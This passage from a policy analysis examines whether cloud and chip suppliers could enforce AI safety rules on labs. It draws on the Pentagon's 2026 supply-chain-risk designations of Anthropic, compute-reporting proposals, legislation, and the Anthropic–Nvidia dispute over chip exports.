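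The three cloud companies might not have chosen the Pentagon over Anthropic. They and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, while Anthropic had promised Microsoft alone $30 billion three months earlier. But the government also regulates these companies and buys much more from them than that contract covers.

The formal notice that Anthropic received on March 4 was much narrower. Amodei said it applied only to customers using Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts, Fortune (2026) reported. Government lawyers later told the court that contractors could use Claude for other work. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The Pentagon also made a second designation under a different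 law.

| Order | What it required of military contractors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post of February 27 | End all business with Anthropic, including selling it compute | Struck down in August |
| Designation under section 3252 of US defence law | Keep Anthropic's products out of contracts for national security systems | Struck down in August |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Keep Anthropic's products out of covered defence contracts | Upheld in September; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

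Only Hegseth's post threatened Anthropic's compute. The designations restrict what contractors buy from Anthropic, so they do not stop cloud companies from renting chips to it.

### How the suppliers responded

Google said it could still work with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, and Amazon said its cloud customers could keep using Claude for such work (*Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work*, 2026). Microsoft's lawyers reached the same conclusion, and The Decoder (2026) reported that Microsoft would keep offering Claude in its office software, GitHub and its AI Foundry to everyone except the defence department.

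Microsoft also supported Anthropic in court, asking the judge in a March 10 brief to suspend the designation temporarily (Microsoft, 2026). It complained that the Pentagon had given itself six months to replace Claude but had given contractors no time, and it worried that the government might still try to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Microsoft added that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or put the country in a position where machines could start a war by themselves.

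Nvidia was more cautious. A trade group that includes Nvidia wrote to Hegseth expressing concern about using such a label in a contract dispute, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). The letter did not name Anthropic. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said before the deadline that the conflict was "not the end of the world", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says conflict between Pentagon and Anthropic*. He later argued that companies should not block lawful national security uses of AI, according to the news site Parameter.

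There is no public report of a supplier withholding compute from Anthropic because of the order. A judge suspended the order on March 26, and Amazon and Google announced large new compute deals with Anthropic in April. SpaceX, a major military contractor, did the same in May. Anthropic kept its two restrictions. As evidence about compute, the episode therefore reaches only the first grade, a threat.

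The cloud companies kept doing business with Anthropic after Hegseth's ban, but this is weak evidence that suppliers would resist a lawful order. The government conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban all business with Anthropic, so the companies took little legal risk by continuing. But as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out, the Pentagon could have enforced the ban quietly by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it.

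The order did more damage among Anthropic's customers. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the US Food and Drug Administration. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon's actions have cost it billions of dollars in business.

### Why two courts disagreed

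On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it and denied the company a fair chance to respond. Lin also found that the section 3252 designation did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and could not change or shut down Claude inside the Pentagon's systems. The day after the designation, the official whose memo justified it had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

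A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 in a two-to-one ruling. The majority held that a supply-chain risk under that law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks it considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

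In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Meanwhile, contractors have to keep Claude out of the defence work the order covers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same reasoning against other US companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A lab that wanted defence customers would then have a reason to drop such restrictions before anyone threatened it.

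The government can also act on a lab directly, without going through its compute suppliers. On June 12 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic responded within days by disabling both models for every customer, until the government lifted the controls 18 days later.

### Using suppliers to enforce safety rules

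*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues, sets out the main proposal for safety. It argues that compute suppliers should protect AI systems from theft and attack, keep records that governments can use, verify what customers are doing, and act against those who break the rules. Egan and Heim had already proposed identity checks in 2023, modelled on banks' checks against money laundering.

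A supplier can learn a lot about a training run without reading the customer's code or data. Suppose a customer rents 100,000 H100 chips. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. The customer would pass 10^26 operations, a threshold used in several US rules, after about 29 days. The supplier's billing records show the number of chips and the hours. If all the chips are busy for weeks and exchange a lot of data with each other, the customer is probably training a model, because the load from serving users rises and falls during the day.

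The supplier could then ask whether the customer had reported the run to the government, and alert officials if it had not. Officials could order the supplier to stop service if the customer had broken a rule.

A lab that uses several clouds is harder to monitor. If it split 10^26 operations equally among three suppliers, each would see only a third of the total and none would have to report it. Labs would struggle to divide one training run this way, but they could move later stages of training to another cloud. A regulator would therefore need to combine the suppliers' records.

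### What governments adopted and dropped

| Measure | What it asked of compute suppliers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) and proposed rule (2024) | Check the identity of foreign customers and report their large training runs | Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Identify customers renting enough compute to train a very large model, and be able to shut them off | The governor vetoed it |
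| EU AI Act (2024) | No similar duty; developers must notify officials of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | In force |
| US export guidance (2025) | Watch for foreign customers training models for certain military or weapons uses | Issued in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | No similar duty; large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |

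Lawmakers have mostly given safety duties to developers and used suppliers to enforce export controls. The 2023 US order came closest to the plan by Heim and colleagues. The order also required companies that owned very large computing clusters to report them, which would have covered labs that do not rent compute. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it singled out the largest models, so the veto is weak evidence about the merits of customer checks.

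In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use through the cloud. The bill is meant to keep computing power from foreign adversaries, and it would not require US labs to test their models.

### Suppliers' own safety terms

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have each published a framework for managing severe risks from advanced AI. These frameworks mainly govern models the companies develop themselves. They do not require labs that rent the companies' chips to follow similar rules.

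Cloud suppliers' standard terms ban uses such as cyberattacks and other illegal activity, and let the supplier suspend customers who break the rules. The terms do not require a lab to test a model for dangerous abilities before training or releasing it, though a secret contract might. The closest known example of such a requirement is the joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI, but Microsoft, the supplier, reportedly skipped a review.

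Suppliers sometimes enforce their terms against important customers. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had checked the report using its own business records, without looking at the customer's data. So a supplier can investigate a customer while respecting confidentiality, but Microsoft acted only after journalists had found the problem.

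### Problems with suppliers as enforcers

A cloud company that cut off Anthropic for breaking a safety rule would hurt its sales and investment, so it would have a strong reason to overlook violations. It could also be too strict, because it sells competing models. Google, for example, could delay a rival to Gemini by asking for more safety documents. Heim and colleagues propose giving suppliers legal duties, which would leave them less discretion to be too lenient or too strict.

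Reports on training runs would also contain information that a competitor could use, such as the size and timing of a run, to estimate when a lab will release its next model. Suppliers already know much of this about their own customers, but a reporting rule could spread it to more people inside or outside the supplier. A regulator could limit this risk by collecting only the customer's identity and total compute, and by barring the supplier's own AI teams from seeing the reports.

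Rules for cloud customers would also miss labs whose parent companies own their chips. Epoch AI estimates that three such labs, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, had 52 percent of the compute available to the five leading labs at the end of 2025. Rules that applied only to rented compute would put OpenAI and Anthropic at a disadvantage and would not cover about half of that compute. A government could instead regulate the few chip makers that all five labs depend on, though a chip maker usually cannot switch off chips it has already sold. Cen and colleagues suggest that mapping such dependencies could show where regulation is most likely to work.

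The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also suggests that officials who could order a cloud company to stop serving an unsafe lab might use that power against a lab that had criticised them. Clear rules, advance notice and a right of appeal would make such retaliation harder. Lin found that the government had acted without giving Anthropic notice or a chance to respond, and had shown no emergency that justified doing so. These protections would also slow enforcement, so a safety law would need an exception for urgent dangers.

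### Anthropic and Nvidia on chip exports

Anthropic has publicly opposed Nvidia, one of its suppliers, on a policy worth billions of dollars to Nvidia. In April 2025, Anthropic supported the AI diffusion rule, which limited US exports of advanced chips, and asked for stronger measures against smuggling. Nvidia, which wanted to sell more chips abroad, responded that American companies should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about how smugglers hid chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule the next month.

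In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic planned to use up to one gigawatt of Nvidia systems. The investment does not appear to have stopped Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from criticising chip exports. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he compared selling advanced AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

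Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has continued to criticise how AI leaders talk about risk. Asked in March 2026 how Anthropic could have handled the Pentagon better, he said that "warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026)). In July he urged Washington not to give in to "science fiction" fears about AI, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). He did not name Anthropic or OpenAI, both of which had pressed the government to take the risks of advanced AI seriously.

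There is no public evidence that Nvidia withheld chips from Anthropic over the dispute. Retaliation would have been awkward, because Anthropic gets much of its Nvidia capacity through cloud companies that are among Nvidia's biggest customers, and it can also use chips from Google and Amazon. Anthropic also stood to benefit commercially from export limits, which make it harder for Chinese labs to compete. So its willingness to oppose Nvidia on this issue is weaker evidence of what it would do if a supplier objected to a safety measure that cost Anthropic money.
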